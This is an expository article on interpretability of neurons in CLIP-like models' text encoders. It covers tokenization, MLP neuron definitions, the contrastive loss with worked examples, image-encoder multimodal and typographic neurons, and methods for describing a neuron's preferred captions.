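# Text-side neurons in contrastive vision-language models and the abstract concepts they encode

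## How a contrastive model reads a caption, and what counts as a text-side neuron

A contrastive vision-language model consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on pictures and their captions from the web. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Training moves the vectors of matching pictures and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so a user can then compare any picture with any sentence by comparing their vectors. OpenAI presented CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs to predict which caption goes with which image. To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and chooses the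 caption whose vector is closest to the picture's.

The text encoder contains thousands of hidden units, or neurons, each of which produces a number that rises for some inputs and stays near zero for others. Some of these units presumably respond to the names of things, such as dogs. Captions also contain punctuation, complaints and expressions of mood, and it is an open question how far single units respond to these, and whether any encode a concept that no picture shows. Few published studies examine single neurons in the text encoder. Most work on "CLIP neurons" concerns the image encoder, and some work on CLIP's concepts concerns the final vectors rather than hidden units, so readers need to know where in the network a number was measured to interpret a finding.

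### From characters to vectors

The released model CLIP ViT-B/32 is named after its image encoder but also comes with a particular text encoder. To process a caption, a program called a tokenizer first splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer*, an adapted copy of OpenAI's tokenizer, shows the rules. The program converts the text to lower case, collapses runs of white space, and splits the result into chunks. Each unbroken run of letters, each digit and each run of other symbols becomes a chunk, and English endings such as "'t" and "'re" are separated from their words. Byte pair encoding then divides rare chunks further and leaves common words whole. The caption "A sad dog!" becomes six tokens: a start marker, "a", "sad", "dog", "!" and an end-of-text token.

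Each token is an integer. In the example on Docs.rs' *instant_clip_tokenizer* page, "Hi there" becomes 49406, 1883, 997, 49407, where the first and last numbers are the start and end markers. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) gives the vocabulary size as 49,152, while Hugging Face's *CLIP* documentation gives 49,408. The tokenizer code supports the larger figure, since it builds the vocabulary from 512 single-byte symbols, 48,894 merged pieces and the two markers.

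These rules partly determine what a neuron can respond to. Punctuation reaches the network as separate tokens, so a neuron could respond to commas. Because the network never receives capital letters, "SAD" and "sad" are the same input, and no neuron in this text encoder can pick up the emphasis of a word in capitals.

Captions vary in length, so OpenMMLab's code fills the rest of a fixed row of 77 positions with zeros. Zero is also the number of a real token, one of the two forms of the exclamation mark. (A "!" that stands alone, as in the example, has a different number.) An average of activations over all 77 positions would therefore include dozens of exclamation marks that are not in the caption. Hugging Face's tokenizer pads with the end-of-text token instead, which complicates studies of how sentences end.

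The encoder then looks up each token in a table that holds a vector of 512 numbers for each vocabulary entry, and adds a second vector of the same length that depends only on the token's position. The first layer therefore receives one vector per position, and the vector for "dog" as the fourth token differs slightly from the vector for "dog" as the ninth.

### The layers, and the neuron inside them

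Twelve layers of the same design follow. Backprop, a Python library, reproduces OpenAI's model code in its documentation, and the code for one layer comes down to two additions:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. In the attention step, each position takes a weighted average of the information at other positions, with weights that depend on the content. In CLIP's text encoder, a mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, so information moves only from left to right.

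The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. Write $h$ for the normalised vector of 512 numbers at one position. Then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{u}{1+e^{-1.702u}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, the function $\sigma$ acts on each of the 2,048 separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings them back to 512. A text-side neuron is one of those 2,048 hidden units. For neuron $n$, with $w_n$ the $n$-th row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_n$ the $n$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$, the activation is

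$$a_n = \sigma(w_n \cdot h + b_n)$$

and the neuron adds the vector $a_n v_n$ to its position. So $w_n$ determines what the neuron responds to and $v_n$ determines what it does about it. The function $\sigma$ makes the response lopsided: an input of 2 yields an activation of about 1.94, an input of −2 yields about −0.06, and no input can push the activation below roughly −0.16. This is why researchers usually describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it strongly. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, use the same definition (the activation after the non-linearity, times a column of the output matrix) for the image encoder.

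In a model in the style of ViT-B/32, with the sizes that Hugging Face lists, the text encoder has 12 layers of 2,048 hidden units, or 24,576 neurons. The image encoder has 12 layers of 3,072, or 36,864 neurons. Each text-side neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so the six tokens of "A sad dog!" produce 147,456 activations, and a statement like "this neuron responds to sadness" doesn't specify the position at which it responds.

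Researchers study MLPs partly because they make up most of a transformer's parameters, as *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) notes in a study of CLIP's image encoder. In this text encoder, MLPs hold most of the weights within the layers, about 25.2 million against 12.6 million for attention, but not most of the total, because the table of token vectors holds another 25.3 million. The encoder may store much of its information about individual words in that table, which it uses before any neuron is computed.

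### What backward-only attention allows

The mask makes a neuron's activation at any given word depend only on that word and the ones before it, whatever the training data were. For example, the captions "A sad dog!" and "A sad dog." produce identical activations in all twelve layers up to and including "dog". The activations can first differ at the punctuation mark, and then at the end-of-text token.

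A neuron at "dog" can respond to *sad dogs* in particular, since "sad" came earlier. Even first-layer neurons can do this, because attention comes before the MLP within each layer. But no neuron at "sad" can respond differently to "sad dog" and "sad song", because the noun comes later. At the start marker, which has nothing before it, each neuron has the same activation for every caption.

CLIP takes its result from the end-of-text position, the only one with access to the whole caption. After the twelfth and last MLP, no attention step moves information between positions, so a last-layer neuron affects the caption's vector only through its activation at the end-of-text token. A strong response at a comma there, for example, has no effect. In the first eleven layers, a response at the comma can affect the vector if a later attention step picks it up. Padding comes after the end-of-text token,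 so it cannot affect the vector.

A neuron's activation at a word therefore reflects the caption only up to that word, while its activation at the end-of-text token reveals more about the caption as a whole. The end-of-text token seems the more natural place to look for something like mood, which often depends on how a sentence ends.

### Read-out and the contrastive loss

To obtain the caption's vector, the encoder takes the 512 numbers at the end-of-text position and multiplies them by a learned matrix. In the notation of *TuneVLSeg* (2024),

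$$z = P^{T} W_K^N$$

where $W_K^N$ is the vector at the end-of-text position $N$ after the last layer $K$, and $P$ is the projection. (Backprop's copy of the code has one more layer normalisation just before this step. It also finds the right position by a neat trick: the end-of-text token has the highest number in the vocabulary, so the program looks for the largest integer in the row.) Division by its own length then gives the vector a length of one. The image encoder ends the same way, and the space in which the two outputs meet is the shared embedding space. For ViT-B/32 it has 512 dimensions. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

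The loss, the quantity that training reduces, compares every image in a batch with every caption in it. For $N$ pairs, with $x_i$ the vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ that of its caption, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write it as

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

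In the first term, the captions are the options in a multiple-choice question about image $i$. In the second, the images are the options for caption $i$, which makes the loss symmetric. The learned scale $t$ enlarges the differences between scores. It starts at about 14.3 in Hugging Face's configuration, but a value of 10 keeps the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the batch holds two pairs, and the encoders currently produce these (invented) similarities:

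| | "A sad dog!" | "A sunny beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Photo of the beach | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the first row by 10 gives 3 and 2. The dog photo's own caption therefore gets probability $e^3/(e^3+e^2) = 0.731$, and the negative logarithm of that, 0.313, is its loss. The beach photo's caption gets $e^{2.5}/(e^{1}+e^{2.5}) = 0.818$, for a loss of 0.201. Down the columns, the dog caption's own photo gets probability $e^3/(e^3+e^1) = 0.881$ (loss 0.127), and the beach caption's photo gets $e^{2.5}/(e^2+e^{2.5}) = 0.622$ (loss 0.474). The total loss is the average of these four losses, 0.279. If the encoders gave every photo and caption pairing the same similarity, it would be $\log 2$, or 0.693.

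Now suppose that training lowers the similarity between the dog photo and the beach caption from 0.20 to 0 and changes nothing else. The loss falls to 0.114, even though neither matching pair has become more similar, because the loss depends on the margin between matching and mismatched pairs within the batch.

The loss depends on a caption only through its final vector, so training changes a text-side neuron's weights only insofar as the change helps match captions to images. This matters for concepts that cannot be pictured. Ordinary language models instead learn to predict the next word, and *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes "next-token neurons" in them, including one specialised for the token "an". CLIP's text encoder has the same left-to-right mask but is not trained to predict words, so there is no obvious reason to expect such neurons in it. Findings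 about neurons in language models are therefore at best a source of guesses about CLIP.

Findings about CLIP do not automatically apply to its successors. Zhai and colleagues' model, SigLIP, replaces the multiple-choice loss with a separate yes-or-no question for each image-caption combination, and keeps at most 16 tokens of text. *SigLIP 2* (2025) allows 64 tokens, still in lower case, and combines the positions with a learned attention step instead of reading the output at the end-of-text token, as CLIP does. *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (2022) uses a text encoder without a backward-only mask, and reports that this and other departures from CLIP's text encoder made only marginal differences. An entry in the commit history on SemanticDiff suggests that Hugging Face's version of SigLIP also lacks the mask. Without the mask, a neuron at the first word may depend on the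 last word, and the limits described above no longer apply.

### Four units that are easy to confuse

People discussing CLIP sometimes, but not always, use "neuron", "feature", "dimension" and "text neuron" interchangeably. The counts below are for ViT-B/32.

| Unit | Where it sits | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Text-side neuron | Hidden layer of an MLP in the text encoder | 24,576 |
| Coordinate of the output vector | Shared embedding space | 512 |
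| SAE feature | A separate network, trained on the model's activations | As many as the researcher chooses |
| Image-encoder neuron that responds to written words | Inside the image encoder | An unknown share of 36,864 |

The loss gives no individual meaning to any of the 512 coordinates of the output vector. It depends only on dot products, and rotating all image vectors and all caption vectors by the same rotation $R$ leaves every dot product unchanged: $(Rx)\cdot(Ry) = x\cdot y$. The rotated model is exactly as good, but its coordinates are different mixtures of the old ones. The hidden units of an MLP can't be rotated in this way, because $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately and a rotation before that step would change the result. This is the main reason to think a single neuron *might* mean something, though it doesn't guarantee that it does.

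A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for some property of the input. It may or may not coincide with a single neuron. Suppose that one direction in $h$ stands for sadness and another for rain, and that a neuron's weight vector $w_n$ has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0.8 with the second. The neuron will respond to both sad captions and rainy ones. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. Gandelsman and colleagues report such neurons in the image encoder of ViT-B/32. The texts that best described the effect of one neuron in layer 9 included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. The paper's experiments did not cover the text encoder's neurons, but its MLPs have the same form, so polysemantic neurons would be unsurprising there too.

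Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get at the directions themselves. An SAE is a small additional network that takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a large learned set. In the standard form,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while a penalty keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry of $f$ is one SAE feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. There are usually far more features than there are numbers in $x$, and how many, and how sparse, are the researcher's decisions. An SAE feature is therefore partly a product of the tool: a second SAE with other settings may divide the same activations differently, whereas the 24,576 neurons are fixed once CLIP is. It also matters which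 activations went in. An SAE trained on the final caption vectors finds directions in the shared embedding space, which may be informative about the text encoder but are not neurons in it.

The term "text neuron" is most misleading when it refers to a neuron in the image encoder. Some units in CLIP's image encoder respond to text in photographs, such as the lettering on a shop sign, but they receive only pixels, never a caption. The best-known case, mentioned in the survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), is OpenAI's "multimodal neurons", which respond to a concept both in ordinary pictures and in pictures of words. An experiment in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) used a different CLIP model, whose image encoder is a convolutional network called ResNet-50, and covered 512 of the 2,048 neurons in that network's last layer before pooling. An older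 automatic method, MILAN, labelled 168 of the 512 "text". The paper's newer method found narrower descriptions for some of them, such as lettering connected with video games. These neurons detect lettering in images, so they are not among the 24,576 MLP neurons in ViT-B/32's text encoder, even though each MLP layer there also has 2,048 neurons.

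## Abstract concepts in CLIP's image encoder, and the question they raise about text

The search for abstract concepts in CLIP's neurons began in the image encoder. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published in the online journal Distill, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported that many of the encoder's neurons respond to a theme rather than to a particular shape or texture. One responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic drawings of him, spiders, and pictures of the word "spider". The team named these "multimodal neurons" after cells that neuroscientists had found in the human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs and drawings of a famous person and to the person's written name.

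### The layer, the models and the evidence

The CLIP models in the study use a ResNet as their image encoder. The team found multimodal neurons in models of several sizes and focused on a mid-sized one, RN50-x4. They surveyed the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons in RN50-x4, judging by the article's remark that 64 of them make up 2.5%.

The survey drew on three kinds of evidence: feature visualizations, dataset examples and responses to written words. For a feature visualization, a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation, and the researcher examines the result. Dataset examples are the images in a large collection that activate the neuron most. To test written words, the team rendered English words as images and listed those that produced the strongest responses. Feature visualization works poorly for a neuron that responds to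 faces, logos and lettering, because the resulting image tends to mix these or show only one. The team therefore added a term to the optimization objective that steers the image towards a chosen kind of content, such as faces or text.

The team sorted a sample of 50 neurons from this layer by hand to estimate how many a person could interpret. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable, 9 (18%) polysemantic but with facets they could interpret, and 3 (6%) not yet interpretable. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 64% to 88%. The researchers did the sorting themselves, and they called a neuron interpretable if they could name a theme for it, which doesn't show that the name is right. The percentages describe one layer of an image encoder, and there is no reason to expect the same ones in a text encoder.

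For a few neurons, the team collected images from the whole range of activation instead of only the top. A labeller sorted these images without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. For a Donald Trump neuron, the labeller sorted about 650 images, and more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The strongest activations of an East Africa neuron came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are far more common but don't appear among the top examples, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity.

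The team could not find a neuron for some concepts. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the work that CLIP can often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but that the researchers found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a neat combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They supposed that CLIP encodes the information as a direction or in some more complicated form. The same could be true of any concept in the text encoder, so failing to find a single neuron for a concept is weak evidence that the encoder doesn't represent it.

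### Abstractions, word endings and question marks

The article sorts its neurons into families, such as regions, people, brands, art styles and emotions. One family, "abstract concept neurons", holds those that did not fit elsewhere. The article also describes neurons for abstractions outside this family. An entrepreneurship neuron responds to California on a map. A "positivity" neuron responds to pictures of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". OpenAI describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and other neurons that appear to count.

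All of these neurons respond to something visible. Finance has no appearance of its own, but it is statistically associated with visible things such as piggy banks and dollar signs. The study therefore shows that a network whose only input is pixels can have units for concepts we would call abstract. It did not look for concepts that are not associated with anything visible, and a study of image neurons could hardly find them.

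A second family of neurons responds to the form of writing rather than its meaning. The activation of the article's main example, the "-ing" detector, depends roughly on Levenshtein distance, the number of letters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. The detector also tolerates changes in font size and rotation. The team suspected that such neurons help the model represent text it can't fully read. A text-side neuron for "-ing" would have to develop differently, because CLIP's tokenizer keeps common words whole. The text encoder receives "running" and "singing" as two unrelated integers and has no letters to compare.

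One neuron in CLIP's image encoder responds most strongly to question marks. It also contributes to representing "curious", one of many emotion words that the article describes as combinations of image neurons. The neuron responds to question marks drawn or printed in an image, and captions about curiosity score higher with images that activate it. This evidence is too narrow to show that CLIP has a neuron for questions in general. The text encoder processes a "?" at the end of a caption as a token, so the image neuron never receives it.

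### How the image encoder reads written words

Much of this evidence depends on the image encoder's ability to read, meaning only that its output depends on which word is in the picture. Goh and colleagues tested this by feeding the encoder pictures of words and subtracting the average output over all words. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", which resembles it only in spelling. Some neurons showed the same mixture of related meanings and similar spellings. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, although the team could not rule out coincidence.

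Two studies from 2022 suggest different answers about how far this reading extends to meaning. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* used the image encoder alone to match pictures of words to photographs, such as a picture of the word "playground" to a playground scene. Accuracy was far better than chance, though lower than with real captions. CLIP could also retrieve pictures of nonsense strings, so it must encode letters to some extent even when they have no meaning. *Language-biased image classification* found that adding words to photographs did not change the image encoder's representations in a way that was selective for the word's category. These results are compatible if the encoder links a word on its own to a matching scene but does not fully merge word and scene when both appear in the same picture.

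Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, measured how strongly writing competes with the rest of an image. They used the Stroop task from psychology, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour, and made 100 images by pairing ten words with ten inks. For each image, CLIP chose among ten captions about the word and, separately, among ten about the ink. On the 90 images where word and ink disagreed, it picked the right word in 97.8% of cases and the right ink in 20%. SigLIP-2 reached 100% for the word and only 5–6% for the ink. When the researchers replaced the colour words with scrambled nonwords, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink, so the errors seem to come from the word itself and not from the presence of letters.

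Teker and colleagues then examined the vectors that CLIP's image encoder produces. Directions for words were about twice as long on average as directions for ink colours (6.36 compared with 2.99), and the colour directions were nearly parallel to one another. Editing an image's vector along a word direction changed CLIP's preference in every pair of words they tried, compared with 37% for ink colours. They warn that their method may underestimate colour if CLIP spreads it over more dimensions. These directions are in the shared embedding space, so they do not identify neurons. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons in a ResNet-like CLIP image encoder. It reports units that respond to a colour both as a colour and as a written word, in earlier layers than one might expect for such an abstract response.

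Newer CLIP models often use a vision transformer, which has attention heads as well as MLP neurons, and the heads seem to do much of the processing of written words. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) overlaid photographs with the name of an object that was not in them. At each layer, they trained two linear classifiers, one to predict the depicted object and the other the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word was low in early layers, then rose abruptly in the second half and ended above 99%. This rise came after layers with a few heads that attend mostly to the lettering in the image. Attention steps raised the accuracy of both classifiers, while MLP steps tended to lower it.

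To test whether those heads matter, Hufe and colleagues removed the heads' contribution to the position that supplies the network's output. They needed to switch off at most 10.1% of all heads. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with misleading words rose by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures fell by less than one point. This is causal evidence, which is much stronger than a list of top examples.

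Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, located such heads in five CLIP image encoders without using class labels. They trained a network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that learns separate features for each attention head. The features of some heads responded to images that look alike, such as photographs of mallards. Those of other heads responded to images with only lettering in common, and one of these features grouped "Tamron" with "Tabor", which suggests similarity of letters more than of meaning. When the researchers suppressed the second kind of head, average accuracy on one set of pictures with misleading words rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 81.5% to 80.5%. They sometimes call the learned features "neurons", but the features belong to the added network, not to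 CLIP.

Neither result contradicts the 2021 survey, because a ResNet has no attention heads before its final pooling step. But both suggest some caution about using neurons as the unit of study. CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer, and if its attention heads play a comparable role in processing captions, a catalogue of its MLP neurons would miss part of that processing.

### The argument for inverse grounding

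Goh and colleagues explained the abstract neurons with an argument about both encoders. Models of language, including simple word embeddings, tend to learn features for abstract topics. CLIP is trained to match captions with images, so either the text side loses its abstract features or the vision side develops analogues of them. The team had found such analogues and concluded that the second had happened, at least in part.

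They called the result "inverse grounding". Researchers use "grounding" to describe training a language model on another domain, such as images, in the hope of tying its words to things in the world. In CLIP, language also seems to shape vision, giving the vision side abstract features. The finance neuron would be an example. A piggy bank doesn't look like a dollar sign, but captions about money go with both.

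The argument is plausible as an account of the image encoder. As a guide to the text encoder it has a gap, because the two options do not exhaust the possibilities. A text encoder could keep an abstract feature that has no analogue on the vision side, at a small cost. Suppose that a caption's vector has length one, and that we add to it a component of length $c$ at right angles to every image vector. After the vector is scaled back to length one, its similarity to each image shrinks by the same factor:

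$$x\cdot y' = \frac{x\cdot y}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

With $c = 0.3$ the factor is 0.958, so a similarity of 0.30 becomes 0.287. The ranking of images for that caption stays the same. If every caption had such a component, a slightly larger scale $t$ in the loss would cancel the effect. Features can also exist in the hidden layers without reaching the final vector, although training does not reward them.

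Some evidence suggests that the text side lacks part of what language models learn. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that these encoders do worse than the ordinary language models BERT and RoBERTa on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The same encoders strongly associate words with visual attributes. This is consistent with "giving up" language features, though an encoder trained only to match captions to images may never have acquired them. GLUE also measures the output of whole encoders, so a low score does not show which features are missing, and the missing ones need not be abstract topics.

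The other half of the argument, that abstraction in the vision side comes from language, now looks less certain than it did in 2021. By then the team had already seen what seemed to be similar features in an earlier version of CLIP, which learned to predict caption text instead of matching captions to images. The contrastive loss is therefore probably not essential to these features, though training on captions might be.

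Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested models trained without captions. They rendered 1,481 words and names on photographic backgrounds and measured how each word shifted a model's output, compared with a scrambled patch in the same place. They then checked whether words with related meanings produced similar shifts, controlling for spelling. In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten nearest words, compared with 55% in a CLIP image encoder. Nouns and brands grouped by category about as well as in CLIP. For synonyms, the figures were 6% and 10%, compared with 20% for CLIP and about 70% for text encoders given the same words as text. The older DINOv2 models showed no such structure.

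So an image encoder can arrange written words partly by meaning without any captions, and some of what looked like inverse grounding in CLIP might have arisen from pictures alone. However, DINOv3's images come mainly from public Instagram posts, which may contain a good deal of text, so the models may have learned from the language in those images. The words that showed clear structure were mostly names of things such as countries, brands, animals and foods, and Gjølbye and colleagues leave open whether vision models encode abstract meanings at all. They also measured whole output vectors, not single neurons. An image-only model with a finance neuron would challenge the 2021 argument more directly.

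### Why the study left the text encoder aside

Goh and colleagues limited their analysis to the vision side. They explained that agreement between image neurons and the text encoder could count as another kind of multimodality, but that they found it less interesting because training aims for it. This is fair as a remark about outputs, since the loss rewards their agreement.

The reason doesn't extend to the neurons inside the text encoder, because encoders with identical outputs can have different neurons. A constructed example shows how. Let $s$ and $r$ be directions in the input $h$ of one MLP that stand for sadness and rain, and suppose that the MLP has to add a vector $v_s$ in proportion to the first and $v_r$ in proportion to the second. CLIP's activation function happens to satisfy $\sigma(u)-\sigma(-u)=u$, so two neurons with opposite weights can handle sadness and two more can handle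 rain. But the same sum has another form:

$$v_s\,(s\cdot h)+v_r\,(r\cdot h)=\frac{v_s+v_r}{2}\,\big((s+r)\cdot h\big)+\frac{v_s-v_r}{2}\,\big((s-r)\cdot h\big)$$

The right-hand side also uses four neurons, each of which responds to a mixture of sadness and rain. An encoder built this way gives every caption the same vector as the first encoder does, and so matches it to the same images. A researcher would find neurons for sadness in the first encoder but only polysemantic neurons in the second. Most neurons do not come in such pairs, and nobody has shown that CLIP's do. But the example shows that good alignment between captions and images does not settle whether the text encoder has neurons for abstract concepts.

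### Text that matches an image neuron

The article does bring in the text encoder at one point, and readers could easily take the result for a finding about text-side neurons. To connect captions with image neurons, the team simplified the last step of the network. The image encoder pools its last layer with an attention step, which they treated as linear, an approximation that they themselves call somewhat extreme. The score for an image and a caption then becomes

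$$\mathrm{logit}=\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the caption's vector and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given caption, the product $Wx_{\text{text}}$ holds one weight per image neuron, which indicates how much that neuron's activation counts in favour of the caption.

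One can also start from an image neuron $n$ and look for the text that gives it the largest weight:

$$\text{score}_n(\text{text})=\frac{(W x_{\text{text}})_n}{\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

The team did this by hill climbing, repeatedly changing a string and keeping the changes that raised the score. The results read like garbled social media posts. For the question-mark neuron, the search produced "is always a question" followed by a row of question-mark emoji, and another string that began with "thatbloodyquestion". The team says it picked its examples from a set of 28, so they are not a fair sample.

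The search runs the text encoder but uses only the caption's final vector. Suppose a string full of question marks scores 0.9 for the question-mark neuron. One text-side neuron might supply all of that score, or 300 might supply 0.003 each (ignoring normalisation). The search would return the same string either way, so it describes only the image neuron, through the captions that go with it.

The team also checked the approximation by intervening on image neurons. For each emotion word in its examples, it fed the image encoder a blank image, raised the activation of the image neuron with the largest weight, and confirmed that the word's score went up. The article reports no equivalent causal test of a text-side neuron, which would change the neuron's activation while the text encoder processes a caption and measure the effect on the caption's vector.

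## How a neuron's preferred text is found and tested

To learn what a text-side neuron responds to, a researcher can run many captions through the text encoder, record the neuron's activations, and look for what the captions with high activations have in common. This procedure, called activation analysis, requires only the released model and a collection of captions, but no published study appears to have applied it to single neurons in the text encoder of CLIP or SigLIP. The CLIP studies of individual neurons that *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* discusses are about neurons that process images. The available methods come from work on image encoders, language models and an older caption network, and most would need some adjustment to work on CLIP's text encoder.

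### The closest precedent

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) came closest, several years before CLIP, in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*. They studied Imaginet, a network in which two pathways read the same caption. The visual pathway predicts the vector that a separate image network computes for the matching picture, and the language pathway predicts the next word. Like CLIP's text encoder, the visual pathway turns a caption into a vector that should lie close to an image's vector, but it isn't trained to contrast matching pairs with mismatched ones. It is also a recurrent network, so it reads one word at a time and its hidden units carry their values forward, whereas a neuron in CLIP has a new activation at each position.

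The team trained Imaginet on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with short descriptive captions. They ran held-out captions through it, recorded each hidden unit's activation at each word, and read the phrases ending at the words where its activation was highest. One unit in the visual pathway responded to home electronics, such as phones, remote controls and camera parts, and another to teddy bears. A unit in the language pathway responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving".

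Such lists don't show whether a unit responds to particular words or to something more general. The team therefore trained a classifier to predict each word's grammatical role from the hidden units, the word itself and the words before it. A unit with a large weight in this classifier probably carries information that the words alone do not. Some of these units still looked like word detectors, including a visual-pathway unit for "and" and "or". By reading longer phrases, the team also found a visual-pathway unit that seemed to follow a list of foods. In one caption its activation was modest at "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes".

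Units in the language pathway were more closely associated with grammatical patterns than units in the visual pathway were. The pathways also differed in how closely their units were associated with particular words, but that relative gap was much smaller. This gives some reason to expect that a caption network trained towards images will develop units for topics, but it is weak evidence about CLIP, which has a different architecture and loss. None of the units Kádár and colleagues show responds to punctuation or mood, though MSCOCO's plain captions probably contain little of either.

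### From captions to a description

For CLIP, a researcher would first choose a corpus of captions. A neuron that responds to recipes will look inactive in a corpus without recipes, or will seem to respond to something else. Captions from the web are closer to CLIP's training data than MSCOCO's tidy descriptions are. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* used one million items from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, in its experiment on CLIP's image encoder. The captions from such a collection could be used for the text encoder.

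The researcher then records every neuron's activation at every token. If captions average 12 tokens, a million captions and 24,576 neurons give about 295 billion activations, or 590 gigabytes at two bytes each. In practice, one would keep only the highest activations for each neuron and a random sample of the rest. The researcher should exclude padding tokens, which can make neurons falsely appear to respond to punctuation, and the start marker, where a neuron has the same activation for every caption. If that activation is large, it becomes the maximum for most captions and hides the neuron's responses to other tokens.

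To rank captions, the researcher has to reduce each caption's activations to one number. The obvious candidates are the maximum, the mean and the value at the end-of-text token, and they can disagree completely. Here are invented activations of one neuron for three captions, with the end-of-text token last:

| Caption and activations | Maximum | Mean | End-of-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wow! a dog" (0, 3, 0, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
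| "so so happy" (1, 1, 1.2, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| "a sad dog" (0, 0, 0, 2) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Each caption ranks first under one of the three measures. The maximum detects a response to a single token well, but it doesn't show where the response occurred or whether other tokens shared it. It also favours long captions, because they have more tokens that could produce a high value. The mean suits a neuron that stays active through a whole phrase, but it dilutes a response to one punctuation mark. An activation of 4 at a single "!" and 0 elsewhere gives a mean of 0.8 in a caption of five tokens and 0.2 in one of twenty. The end-of-text value reflects the whole caption, but in all layers except the last it can miss a response at a comma that still affects the caption's vector. Computing all three measures and recording the position of the maximum seems sensible.

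Next, the researcher reads, say, the top 50 captions and a sample from each of several lower bands of activation. The lower bands matter because a neuron's moderate activations may have a different source from its strongest ones, as with the East Africa neuron in CLIP's image encoder. The researcher then writes a description and tests it on captions not used to write it. Ideally, a second person sorts these new captions without seeing their activations.

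### An invented exclamation-mark neuron

In an invented example, a corpus holds 1,000,000 captions, 20,000 of which contain "!". A neuron is active (above a chosen threshold) on 5,000 captions, and 4,500 of these contain "!".

The precision of the description "responds to exclamation marks" is the share of active captions that fit it, 4,500/5,000 or 90%. This is far above chance, since only 2% of all captions contain "!", and someone who reads 20 active captions will find "!" in about 18 of them. The recall is the share of fitting captions on which the neuron is active, 4,500/20,000 or 22.5%. The neuron is inactive on more than three quarters of the captions that contain "!", and a list of top captions can't show this because it leaves those captions out.

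To find a better description, the researcher has to compare the 4,500 captions with the 15,500 that contain "!" but do not activate the neuron. Suppose the 4,500 are mostly greetings, such as "happy birthday!". If 5,000 captions in the corpus contain a greeting with an exclamation mark, and the neuron is active on 4,400 of them, the narrower description has a precision and recall of 88%. It is the better description, but a researcher who looked only at precision would prefer the first description.

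Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. At a lower threshold, the same neuron might be active on 40,000 captions, of which 15,000 contain "!". Precision for exclamation marks would then be 37.5% and recall 75%. A claim that a neuron responds to exclamation marks therefore means little without the threshold, precision and recall.

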